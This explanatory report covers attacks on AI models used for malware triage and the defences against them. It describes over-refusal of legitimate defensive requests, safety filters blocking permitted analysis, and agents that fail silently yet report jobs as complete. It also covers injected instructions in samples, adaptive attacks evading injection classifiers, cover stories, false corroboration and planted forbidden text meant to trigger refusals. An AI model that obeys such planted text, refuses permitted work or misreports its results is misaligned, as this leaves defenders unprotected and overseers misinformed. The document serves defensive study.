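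The technique worked on all four programs. The model's output described a program that prints a greeting as computing a number sequence, and one that creates a file as adding two numbers. The researchers ran the search on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, but the same files also worked against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger one. This transfer matters because an attacker rarely knows which model a SOC uses.

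Ghidra cuts off very long strings, and a truncated attack failed. Gaslight's block exceeds Ghidra's limit, so a model that saw it only through this decompiler setup would probably receive just part of it, though other tools might pass on all of it. The short digests that Basciano and colleagues gave their models would leave even less room for such a block. Selecting and shortening the evidence is useful protection, even when the designers did it only to save space.

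How susceptible newer models are to planted instructions depends heavily on the software around them. Santos-Grueiro planted text in 20 synthetic programs to make GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 propose an unsafe action. The models proposed it in 35 of 40 cases when the software mixed text from the program with the rest of their input, and in 15 of 40 when the software presented that text as data, separate from the analyst's instructions. With clean programs, they proposed it in none of 40 cases.

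In a later test, the same two models worked with real analysis tools on 16 other programs and made no unsafe proposals, although the planted text reached them in all 32 sessions. The programs, the task and the format all differed from the earlier test, so nobody can say which change explains the different result. Neither 35 out of 40 nor 0 out of 32 is a general failure rate for GPT-5.5.

Fetterman advises teams to build their tools to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is the right aim, but the remaining 15 cases show that labelling the text doesn't achieve it. The software can get closer by checking each action the model proposes. In Santos-Grueiro's test, such a check blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 matching requests that really came from the analyst. It can't correct a false summary, though, because writing one requires no forbidden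 action.

### Why filtering helps but falls short

If models can't reliably ignore injected text, a team can try to remove it before it reaches them. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested this on 20 programs with injected text. They had produced the text by searching for wording that succeeded against Qwen3-8B, so all 20 attacks worked on that model. Thirteen also worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

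The simplest filter looks for a fixed pattern, such as the regular format of the markers that separate turns in a model's conversation. These attacks included imitations of those markers. After the researchers changed the format slightly, the filter missed all 20 files, but only 8 still fooled Qwen3-8B and 10 fooled GPT-OSS-120B. So the filter has some value even when an attacker evades it, because changing the format makes some of the attacks fail.

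A language model can recognise a marker or an instruction in more forms than anyone can list in advance. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a small neural network that uses another language model's representation of a text to estimate whether the text contains an attack. They applied it to two kinds of tool output, the list of strings in a file and the decompiled code of its functions.

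| What the classifier reads | Original attacks caught | Reformatted attacks caught | Programs for which an adaptive attack beat both the classifier and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strings | 20 of 20 files | 20 of 20 files | 20 of 20 |
| Decompiled functions | 15 of 24 functions | 17 of 24 functions | 13 of 20 |

When attackers don't adapt to it, the classifier looks excellent on string lists and mediocre on decompiled functions. There are 24 functions because four of the programs each had two functions containing injected text. A system that flagged a whole file if any one function was flagged might catch somewhat more files than the function results suggest.

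The adaptive attacks are the more important test. The researchers' search used the classifier's score for each attempt to look for text that the classifier rated harmless but that still misled the model. In early attempts, the search could change only part of the text and found nothing that got past the classifier. With more freedom, it succeeded for every program when the classifier read string lists, and for 13 of 20 when the classifier read decompiled functions.

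In a further version, the search could also choose which false program to present to the model, and it succeeded for 13 of the 16 programs with a single function. For the other three, it found text that got past the classifier but did not mislead the model. Fooling the classifier and the model together is harder than fooling either alone, which is a reason to keep even a filter that misses some attacks.

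These results are close to a worst case, because an attacker can't normally see the internal scores of a SOC's filter or model. But an attacker can practise on a filter that is freely available or on sale, just as on a commercial model. The experiment was also small, and the programs were far simpler than real malware. The adaptive results are for Qwen3-8B only, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attacks would fool a leading model.

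False alarms are another problem. On a separate test set, the classifier caught every attack, but only 83% of the texts it flagged contained one. The published rates fit a set of 41 texts, 5 with attacks and 36 without, and one false alarm. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 280 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless texts. But one error is too few to estimate the rate reliably, so the true rate could be far lower or higher.

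Fetterman is more optimistic about detection, arguing that the text must always be readable and is therefore always detectable. The premise is roughly right, since a model can't follow an instruction it can't read, but the conclusion is too strong. Crawford and McClure also produced attacks that appeared in the decompiled code but not in the string list, and 18 of the 20 fooled the model. A filter that checked only the string list would have missed them. To have a chance of catching such attacks, a filter has to read everything the model reads, and it must still recognise them as attacks.

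A team must also decide what happens after the filter finds something. In one design Crawford and McClure describe, the system stops before sending anything to the model. This protects the model, but if nobody else picks up the file, it goes unexamined, which is what Gaslight's author wanted. Silently deleting the flagged text and continuing is not much better, because the analyst loses a valuable clue. It is safer to keep the text away from the model, save a copy, and send the file to a person with a note of what the filter found.

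### When an injection attempt is a sign of malice

Some defenders think that injection is partly self-defeating. Developers of legitimate software have little reason to include text telling a malware analyst to call it safe, so the text itself reveals the attack. Koi's discovery supports this view. The company's scanner, which is trained to detect attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the npm package because of the injected line. People then examined the package and its history and found that it stole environment variables.

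Talos uses the same idea to search for malware. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a toolkit with up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit searches information about files, such as their extracted strings and sandbox behaviour, without downloading the files. This makes it fast, but it may miss text that the extraction tools missed. Cadieux likewise advises security teams to treat commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear in a program.

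The strength of this sign depends on how often harmless files contain similar text. Programs built on language models include prompts, security products may store examples of attacks, and researchers upload demonstrations. All 20 of the altered programs at the Naval Postgraduate School would count as injection attempts, though none would harm a computer. A rule that flags only instructions about a malware verdict will raise far fewer false alarms than one that flags any instruction to an AI.

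Text that gives orders to an AI analyst is a much more useful sign of malware in a file that already looks suspicious than in a scan of everything. As an invented example, suppose that a SOC receives a million files, 1% of them malicious, and that such text appears in one in 100 malicious files and one in 10,000 harmless ones. A perfect detector of the text would flag 100 malicious files and 99 harmless ones, so a flagged file would be only about 50% likely to be malicious, even though the text is 100 times as common in malware. If other tools had already narrowed the queue until half the files in it were malicious, about 99% of flagged files would be malicious.

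The argument also depends on something noticing the text, and the model under attack may not. Crawford and colleagues point out that a human analyst would easily spot a long, pointless string as suspicious, but GPT-OSS-120B did not. It ran an extra tool that listed the text each program prints, which turned up strings from the real program that didn't fit the false description. The model still kept that description, in one case explaining the mismatch as leftover code from an older project. The injected text never appeared in the list because the programs did not print it. A SOC that relies on the model to report injection attempts will therefore miss the ones that succeed. The check has to be separate from the model, and if it misses the text, there is no sign to use.

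After a tool finds a hidden instruction, someone still has to work out who wrote it. If one author controls the whole file, the instruction is good evidence against that author. In a project that accepts code from strangers, an outsider could have added it, perhaps to make a harmless program look malicious. Injected text in a log is even weaker evidence about the program that wrote the log, since outsiders can supply the contents of many log fields.

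An attacker can also avoid this giveaway by leaving out the instruction to the AI. FRUITSHELL's comment would still be misleading if it contained only the claim that the script generates prime numbers, and a filter that looks for commands to an AI would miss it.

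## False evidence that models believe

A model can follow every instruction from its operator and still return the wrong verdict. Suppose a program labelled as an invoice viewer encrypts a user's documents, and its author has written inside it that it is a backup tool. The operator has told the model to weigh the evidence. The model classifies the program as benign because backup tools encrypt documents. It has followed only its operator's instructions, but it has treated a claim by the malware's author as a fact about the malware.

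A cover story is text that gives the model false information but no commands, so filtering out commands or labelling the text as data does little to stop it. Cover stories are also hard to tell from honest text, since legitimate programs contain many product names and descriptions of what they do.

Attackers fooled machine-learning products long before security teams used language models. Many older malware classifiers turn a file into a list of numbers, such as the size of each section and how random its bytes look, and compute a score from them. An attacker can create an adversarial example by adding or changing bytes until the score falls below the threshold. The added bytes don't have to mean anything, and the text that Skylight Cyber added to fool Cylance explained nothing about the malware. A cover story, by contrast, works by giving an innocent reason for something suspicious, and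 could mislead a person in the same way. A vendor can retrain a numerical classifier on altered files, but defending against a cover story requires checking whether it is true.

### Cover stories tested on three models

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues published ALIBI, a test of cover stories on malware. They started with 50 malicious Windows programs. Software extracted the metadata, imports and strings from each one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one of four verdicts: benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. It judged 35 of them to be malicious. The attack used only those 35, because a file that the model had already misjudged could not show whether a cover story works.

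They then added a short block of text to each file, claiming that the file belonged to a legitimate security product. The text never runs, and the suspicious imports and strings stayed in the evidence. The researchers settled on the wording before the test and showed each file to each model only once, so they did not try different wordings until one worked. They did not run the altered programs, but infer that the malware still works because they left its code unchanged. They repeated the test with 40 malicious Linux programs.

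| Model | Windows files called benign | Windows files given any verdict below malicious | Linux files called benign | Linux files given any verdict below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Gemini accepted the cover story for most of the Windows files and stated high confidence when it did. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never answered "benign", but they rated 71.4% and 42.9% of the Windows files, respectively, below "malicious", almost always as "suspicious". This can still help an attacker if the security team deals with "malicious" files first.

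Those two percentages probably overstate the effect of the cover story. The researchers chose the 35 files based on Gemini's verdicts and counted every verdict below malicious as a downgrade, even if GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude would have called the unaltered file suspicious. GPT-5.5 Pro called at least nine Windows files "suspicious" both with and without the cover story. If all nine are among the 35, the cover story lowered at most 16 of GPT-5.5 Pro's verdicts, not 25. This doesn't affect the zeros in the "benign" columns.

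GPT-5.5 Pro's stated confidence is better evidence that the cover story affected it. On files that it called malicious both times, its confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's fell by 0.019, which is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

The attack was much weaker on Linux. Choi and colleagues attribute this to a poorer fit between the story and the files, many of which looked like malware for small internet-connected devices. The Linux figures also count all 40 files, whatever verdict the model first gave them, so they aren't directly comparable with the Windows figures.

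The researchers also tested Gemini on the same 35 Windows files with plain override text, which orders the model to call the file benign. The override text changed no verdicts to benign, while the cover story changed 30. This is strong evidence that a model can resist orders and still be easy to deceive, although some orders did work in Fetterman's tests at Talos.

When Claude kept its "malicious" verdict, it often wrote that the self-justifying text was itself suspicious. It also compared the program's imports with those the claimed product would need. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but both checks are sensible.

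The same alterations stopped Windows Defender from detecting 10 of the 39 Windows files it had caught before. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so the added material probably changed the features its rules match. This resembles an older kind of adversarial example much more than a cover story.

### How far the results go

Thirty-five files is a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all the malware that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognises, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%. A model that called none of the 35 files benign could still mislabel up to about 8% of such malware.

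Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so Gemini's 86% may not apply to them. They may well do better, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest of the three models and by far the worst. But the researchers used one fixed text, and an attacker who practises on a newer model could improve on it.

Generic reassurance seems to be a fairly weak attack. Choi took 182 programs, half of them malicious, and added benign-looking material to the stored evidence for the malicious ones. Choi tested three models, none of which appear in ALIBI. When the models gave a direct verdict, the share of malicious files they flagged as suspicious or malicious fell by 4.4 percentage points. When they listed claims for a formula to score, the share did not clearly change. Deleting the fields that list common warning signs lowered the share more, by 10.0 points with direct verdicts and 29.2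 with scored claims. Hiding evidence, as malware writers have done for decades, may therefore still be the bigger problem for many tools.

Averages across models can hide large differences between them. Choi also inserted text resembling instructions and found no clear effect across the three models combined. With scored claims, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before, while GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 it had flagged before.

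### Why reassurance gets less scrutiny

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of a related task, suggests one reason that cover stories work. Models checked C and C++ functions for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis tool. Liu and Gao made some of the notes false, either by describing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or by saying that a check was missing when the code contained it (a false alarm). They compared these with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of false notes from the effect of having any notes.

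False assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws in five of the eleven model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of them. They sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check unprompted. Liu and Gao suggest that the model searches when told something is missing, but moves on when told the work is already done. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

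A cover story is also an assurance, so a model may scrutinise it just as little. The evidence for this is indirect, because the false notes came from a tool that the model had some reason to trust, and the model could check them against the code. It often cannot check a claim about who made a program that way.

### Telling the model to be sceptical

The simplest defence is a better prompt. Choi and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that attackers control a file's strings, section names and metadata, and that it should verify any claims the file's author made in them. The prompt didn't mention cover stories. In a fresh run on the 35 Windows files, Gemini called 29 benign with the ordinary prompt and 15 with the sceptical one. The number it rated below malicious fell from 31 to 22. Every file it called benign with the sceptical prompt was one it had also called benign with the ordinary prompt.

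A few sentences in the prompt produced a large gain, but the tool still called 15 of 35 malicious files benign, so it is unsafe to rely on. The test also included no harmless files, so it can't show whether the prompt makes the model flag too many of them as malicious.

Gains from prompts can also shrink on new material. Liu and Gao rewrote the tool's assurances as claims to verify, which raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 percentage points on the first set of functions. On a second set, the gain was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant. They had chosen this prompt because it did best of four on the first set, so luck probably explains part of the larger gain.

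Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One model call checked each note against the code, and a second made the judgement with a list of the notes the code contradicted. On functions the researchers had not used before, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained 6 points, which could be due to chance. In earlier trials, listing the contradicted notes worked better than silently removing them.

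Choi points out that a second call to the same model may repeat the first call's mistake, so it isn't an independent check. A second call worked in Liu and Gao's study because it was possible to answer the question from the code alone. A model that checks a cover story against other text by the same author may only become more confident in the story.

### One string seen through three tools

A false claim looks stronger when several tools report it. Santos-Grueiro studied this in July 2026 as part of a broader set of errors called RARE, short for Representation-Confusion Attacks in Reverse Engineering. In each case the tools extract something from a file correctly, but the system then gives it a role it hasn't earned:

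- Text from the sample gains authority, and the model acts on it as if an analyst had written it.
- Several views of one source count as corroboration.
- A guess in an earlier note comes back later as an established fact.

Suppose a program contains a planted string that names an ability the program lacks, such as stealing saved passwords. The decompiler Ghidra and two other analysis tools, r2pipe and angr, all report the string. The model now has three records, so the claim that the program steals passwords satisfies a rule that requires several supporting records. But all three tools read the same string, so their agreement shows only that the string is there.

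Santos-Grueiro tested this with RARE-Bench, a collection of purpose-built harmless programs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote reports on 16 programs and cited records to support their claims. Ordinary software then checked the type and number of cited records, and accepted the false claim in all 32 cases.

When a model received the output of only one tool, the false claim never passed the check. In 47 of 48 such reports, the model cited no suitable record for the claim. But using a single tool is a poor solution, because it can also lose true findings. The check accepted 16 of 16 true claims with Ghidra alone, 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr. With all three tools together, it accepted all 32 true claims.

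The better solution is to track each record's provenance, meaning where it came from and who controlled its content. RARE-Guard, Santos-Grueiro's set of defences, gives every record an identifier and stores its history in a table that the model can't edit. The software merges records that trace back to the same source before it counts the evidence. On the same 32 reports, this rejected every false claim and kept every true one. In an earlier test on 20 other programs, the number of false claims accepted fell from 23 of 40 to none, and all 40 true claims were kept.

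The software has to trace the records' history far enough back to find any common source. In half of the 16 programs, the three records pointed to the same place in the file, while in the other half they pointed to different places that derived from one source. Merging only the records with identical locations removed none of the 16 false claims in the second group. The software rejected those claims only when it traced the records back to their common source.

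Grouping also depends entirely on the recorded history. When Santos-Grueiro erased the links between records, grouping changed none of 384 decisions. A SOC that pastes all its tool output into one block of text loses those links, and neither the model nor later software can reliably reconstruct them.

The check still accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 cases where nobody had planted anything, and grouping did not correct these. In all 32 attacked cases, the models also repeated the planted claim in a free-text part of the report, which the check did not affect, so an analyst could read a claim that the system had already rejected. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having software build the final report only from the checked claims.

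The perfect scores come from small programs that Santos-Grueiro designed to produce this error. A broader test covered 30 programs, four models and several kinds of planted material. Without special protection, the planted material raised the rate at which models adopted its false conclusion by only 3.9 percentage points, and the true effect could be zero. False corroboration is a clear flaw in any system that simply counts records, but nobody has measured how often it affects real malware analysis.

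The false claim in this test also made a program look more dangerous than it was. An attacker could use such a claim to send investigators after the wrong thing or to discredit a harmless program. The same counting error could make a cover story look well supported, since its text can also appear in several tools' output.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Showing file content only as data reduced the number of cases in which models proposed unsafe actions from 35 of 40 to 15. Tool authorisation outside the model blocked the remaining 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. This works because the model can't run anything itself and must submit a request that names a tool, the settings, the purpose and the records behind the request. Ordinary software then checks that the tool is on a fixed list, the settings are valid, the analyst has granted permission and the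 job stays within its resource limits. The software refuses requests for an open command line or for a connection to an address that an attacker chose.

Software that checks an agent's permissions limits the damage even if the model is completely deceived. But it doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. If a security operations centre (SOC) lets an agent close alerts, a convincing cover story can lead the model to close the wrong alert with an authorised request. Models can also fail at permitted tasks. The models tested completed the task in only 8 of the 40 cases where an analyst made a permitted request.

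Saved notes need similar care, because a false claim can outlast the analysis that produced it. One agent might write "possibly part of the backup product", and another might later read this as a confirmed identification. RARE-Guard stores each claim with its status and supporting records, and requires new evidence before changing the status from hypothesis to fact.

In Santos-Grueiro's test, the models tried to save an unproved claim as validated in 8 of 16 cases. The evidence check downgraded all eight, and the software saved all 16 claims as hypotheses. When the models read the notes later, none tried to upgrade a claim without new evidence. The test therefore shows that the software preserves a note's status, but not that the software would stop a model from reusing a guess as fact.

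### Which checks settle a claimed identity

Many cover stories depend on a claim about who made the file. Some checks can settle that claim, while others only repeat it.

A code signature is the most useful check for Windows programs. The signer uses a secret key to sign a hash of the program, and a certificate from an organisation that is supposed to verify identities links the matching public key to a name. Changing the signed content breaks the signature, so a valid signature shows that somebody with access to the secret key signed this exact content. Text inside the file claiming that it is signed is not evidence of this.

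| Evidence about the claimed maker | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Maker's name, product name or description inside the file | Nothing, because the file's author wrote it |
| A tool report or AI summary based on that text | Nothing, because it repeats the author's claim |
| A web search for the product | That the product exists, not that this file belongs to it |
| Comparison with the real product's usual size, version format and imports | A mismatch counts against the claim, but a match is only weak support |
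| A hash on the maker's own list of released files | That the file is identical to one the maker released |
| A valid signature with a certificate in the maker's name | That somebody with access to the signing key signed this exact content |
| A sandbox record | What the program did in that run, not who made it |

Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software, rather than the model, verify the signature and compare the name on the certificate with the maker named in the file. The software would then give the model a separate field that marks the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. For Linux, they suggest checking the package's origin and the distribution's records where these exist.

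The researchers didn't build or test this system, but a signature check would probably have undercut ALIBI's Windows cover stories, because they had no legitimate way to sign malware in the claimed maker's name. A missing signature is strong evidence against such a claim if the claimed maker signs everything it releases, but much weaker evidence if it is a small developer who never signs anything.

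Even a valid signature doesn't prove a program is safe. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that signed malware for other criminals, including ransomware gangs. The group abused Microsoft's signing service to create more than a thousand certificates, which Microsoft has since revoked. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) explains that the signatures made malware more likely to run or pass security checks.

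These certificates were real, but the group likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass Microsoft's identity checks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Disrupts Malware-Signing Service Used by Ransomware Gangs*. Many of the certificates lasted only 72 hours, so the group could switch to new ones before revocation had much effect.

An AI analyst should treat a valid signature as evidence of who signed the file, and judge the program's behaviour separately. Checking for the expected maker's signature can expose a false claim of identity. A signature from an unfamiliar name offers little reassurance, especially if the certificate is only a day old. An intruder can also use a genuine program from a well-known maker, such as a remote-control tool that runs at midnight.

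## Refusals that stop an analysis

Hidden instructions and cover stories are usually meant to produce a wrong verdict, but a malware author may only need to prevent one. Commercial AI models refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. Many products also run a safety classifier, a separate filter that checks requests and answers and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. A refusal by either the model or the classifier leaves the analysis without a verdict.

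### Three results that software can confuse

An AI analyst's work on a file can end without an alarm in three ways:

| Result | What happened | What the team has learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" | The model weighed the evidence and judged the file harmless | The model's opinion, which may be wrong |
| "Nothing found" | The model looked for signs of malware in the material it received and reported none | Only that the model recognised nothing bad in that material |
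| No answer | The model or its classifier declined, or the analysis broke down | Nothing about the file |

A person who reads "I can't help with that" knows that nobody has checked the file. A program that reacts only to alarms treats all three results alike. Suppose a company has a language model check every open-source package before its developers can install it:

1. The checking program sends the package's code to the model and asks for a list of problems.
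2. Text in the code triggers the provider's safety classifier, which stops the answer.
3. The checking program receives a short apology instead of a list.
4. It searches the apology for problems, finds none and records a total of zero.
5. The installation system accepts every package with zero problems, so a developer installs the malware.

The error here is in step 4, in ordinary code that the company or its supplier wrote, and the model made no mistake. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists this outcome as "No verdict, treated as a pass" in a table of ways that AI scanners fail. Google's triage workflow allows a similar error, because customers can set it to skip the AI agent's step when the agent produces no result. Skipping the step is safe only if the later steps don't assume that the check took place.

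### Malware that carries forbidden text

Several malware authors tried to cause such refusals in 2026. The largest campaign involved Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that has spread through public code registries since September 2025. It steals developers' access keys, and some versions use them to publish more infected packages. The group behind it released the source code on 12 May 2026, so other people may have launched the later waves.

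A wave known as Hades reached PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, on 8 June. Zscaler counted 37 infected files across 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists another 23 package versions, including some of real genetics research tools. The main malicious file begins with a long comment that has no effect when the program runs but contains fake system instructions and material that AI providers' policies forbid. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes the material as text about nuclear and biological weapons.

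Security companies disagree about what the author wanted. StepSecurity reads the text as an order to report the package as clean, while Socket thinks it could cause a refusal, confuse the model or make it reach a conclusion too early. Both list the same version of one package, ensmallen, so they were probably describing related attacks. The author may not have cared which effect the text had, because a scanner would pass the package if it obeyed the order, or if it refused to analyse the package and counted the refusal as a pass.

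GuardBreaker is ESET's name for a simpler technique, which it found in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. A comment in the script contains a fake request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible, since in other recent attacks the group's malware checked the computer for well-known analysis tools. But a comment is easy to add, so the group could have included it without knowing anything about this target's defences.

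Another malware author tried to use up the model's context window. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. According to Socket, the package also contained prompt injection and comments meant to trigger safety filters.

The effect of such flooding depends on the software around the model. If the software rejects the oversized file, the model returns no answer, which a carefully written program can detect. If the software cuts the file off at the limit, the model receives only the repeated phrase and may accurately report that it found nothing there. The second case is harder to catch because the reply looks like a finished analysis. The software can detect it without a language model by comparing the length of the file with the length of what the model received. Repeated text also compresses to a small fraction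 of its size, so a simple compression check would expose this particular package.

All of these are attempts, as were the fake error messages in Gaslight. There is no well-documented break-in yet in which a scanner's refusal let the malware through. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since a program that records refusals as passes leaves no record that they happened. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one user gave the Hades file to Claude Fable and that the service paused the chat. This is an anecdote, but it shows that the text could stop at least one current product.

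Socket's AI scanner flagged one package from the campaign as malicious, but that package lacked the file with the planted text. The detection therefore doesn't show that the scanner would flag a package containing the text.

### One malicious file in several products

The best public test is in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, took a Shai-Hulud file that opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. He submitted the same file to models through chatbots, through APIs (the interfaces that other programs use to call a model), inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

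Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden malicious code.

Cohen also watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared. The model had already identified the suspicious code and the planted text when the filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. Because the model had already found both, a more capable one would not have helped in those cases.

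Gemini's split result shows that an analyst who tests a file in a chatbot and gets a good answer learns little about how the same company's model will behave in an automated scanner, which uses the API.

Cohen thinks the results depended on whether there was a filter in front of the model, not on which model was smarter. The erased answers support this for Claude. ChatGPT's result is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI's models also have safeguards, which Spence and colleagues switched off for part of their August test. ChatGPT's filter may have recognised that the weapons text was part of a file under examination. If so, a provider can block requests for weapons without also blocking the analysis of files that contain such requests. But the test used a single file in June 2026, so it can't show how often any of these products refuses, and Cohen expects the results to change as providers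 adjust their filters.

### Refusals that no attacker caused

AI models also refuse requests from security staff when nobody has planted anything to trigger a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

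The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into) and zero for log analysis. This suggests that an AI analyst that reads files is more likely to run into refusals than one that reads logs.

The researchers counted three kinds of response as refusals: flat denials, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and general guidance the student couldn't act on. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only, with vague answers in addition to that figure. The difference matters to anyone who builds a scanner, because software can recognise flat denials fairly easily but has difficulty recognising vague answers.

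#### Sensitive words

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times as often as other requests (11.2%). The researchers sorted existing requests by keyword and did not send each request in two different wordings. Students who used these words may also have asked for riskier things, so the words may not explain the whole difference.

The listed sensitive words also appeared in few of the refused requests. The published rates are consistent with about 118 requests containing these words, 36 of which were refused. There were 291 refusals in total, so nearly nine in ten involved requests without any of the words.

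The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. One that used only the presence of sensitive words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. A security team that removes words like "exploit" from its prompts will therefore probably see only a modest drop in refusals.

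#### Stating authorisation

In some requests, students said that they were on the defending team or that the competition was officially approved. The models refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. The models may have learned to refuse requests that contain such claims because people who want to misuse a model often make them too. Students may also have made these claims mainly when they expected a refusal.

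To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the statements, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the wording mattered. Still, some of the fall might have happened without rewriting, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the next attempt.

The refusal rate was 50% when a request contained both sensitive words and a claim of authorisation. This is the study's most striking figure but also its least reliable, because the published rates imply that it comes from about ten requests.

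The finding about authorisation matters for automated tools because they often begin every prompt by telling the model that it is an authorised security analyst. Campbell and colleagues warn that this might increase refusals. They add that a person can rephrase a question after a refusal, while an agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. A team can easily check its own prompt by running the same few hundred files with and without the claim.

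The study tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Because of their age, these figures are a poor guide to today's products. Newer models may be better at recognising defensive work, but they are also far more capable of carrying out attacks, which gives providers a reason to filter more strictly.

### Why providers block work they approve of

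Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of the filters on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It sorts security requests into four categories. It tries to block all prohibited uses, such as writing malware or helping it evade antivirus software. It also blocks high-risk but legitimate professional work, such as building exploits, until it has better ways to limit access to trusted people. It allows many low-risk requests, such as searches for flaws that other available models can already find. The fourth category is benign use, which includes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering.

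Anthropic thus wants to allow malware analysis. But its classifiers also block requests within what it calls a safety margin, meaning harmless and low-risk requests that don't look clearly safe. A wider margin stops more dangerous requests but also more legitimate ones, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A security team can therefore be refused help with work that the policy permits.

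The best argument for such filters is that a provider usually can't tell who is asking. A request to explain how a piece of malware avoids detection could come from an analyst or from the malware's author, who wants to improve it. If the model is much better than anything else available, mistaking an attacker for an analyst could give the attacker an ability he couldn't get elsewhere.

Campbell and colleagues reply that refusals mostly hurt defenders. An attacker can use a model without safeguards, or retrain one to remove them, while a company's security staff generally have to use approved products. This argument is convincing for tasks that freely available models already do well. Cohen's local copy of Qwen found the malware that Claude's filter stopped Claude from describing. Blocking that analysis therefore denied an attacker very little, and the malware's author already knew what it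 did.

The reply is weaker for tasks that only the best models can do, because sending an attacker to an inferior model slows him down. Anthropic applies roughly this test to flaw-finding, where it tries to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. By the same test, explaining an ordinary malware sample should almost always be allowed, but it is difficult to build a classifier that can distinguish requests to explain a sample from requests to improve it.

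Defenders protested over Fable 5 soon after its release, mainly against the American government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon raised concerns. People familiar with the concerns said Amazon had found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a flaw is real. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter against the restriction, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it.

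Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings. She said the prompts supported defensive work and any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again worldwide, with the wider safety margin. The trade-off she described is real, but how much defenders lose is unknown without a current version of the competition study.

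### What to do with a refusal

A refusal should never count as a verdict that a file is clean. Zscaler and Cohen both recommend this rule, which is easy to build into software. The checking program can require an explicit verdict in a fixed format and a record of which parts of the file the model received. It then treats anything else, such as an apology, a vague paragraph, an error message or half a report, as no answer. This is safer than searching replies for typical refusal phrases, since the search would miss a new phrase.

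A tool should not treat a refusal as a verdict that the file is malicious either. Ordinary defensive work can trigger a refusal, so a tool that deleted every file the model declined to read would delete harmless files too. Text planted to cause a refusal, however, is itself evidence of malice, as are orders to an AI analyst, so the software should save that text for whoever handles the file next.

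#### Escalation

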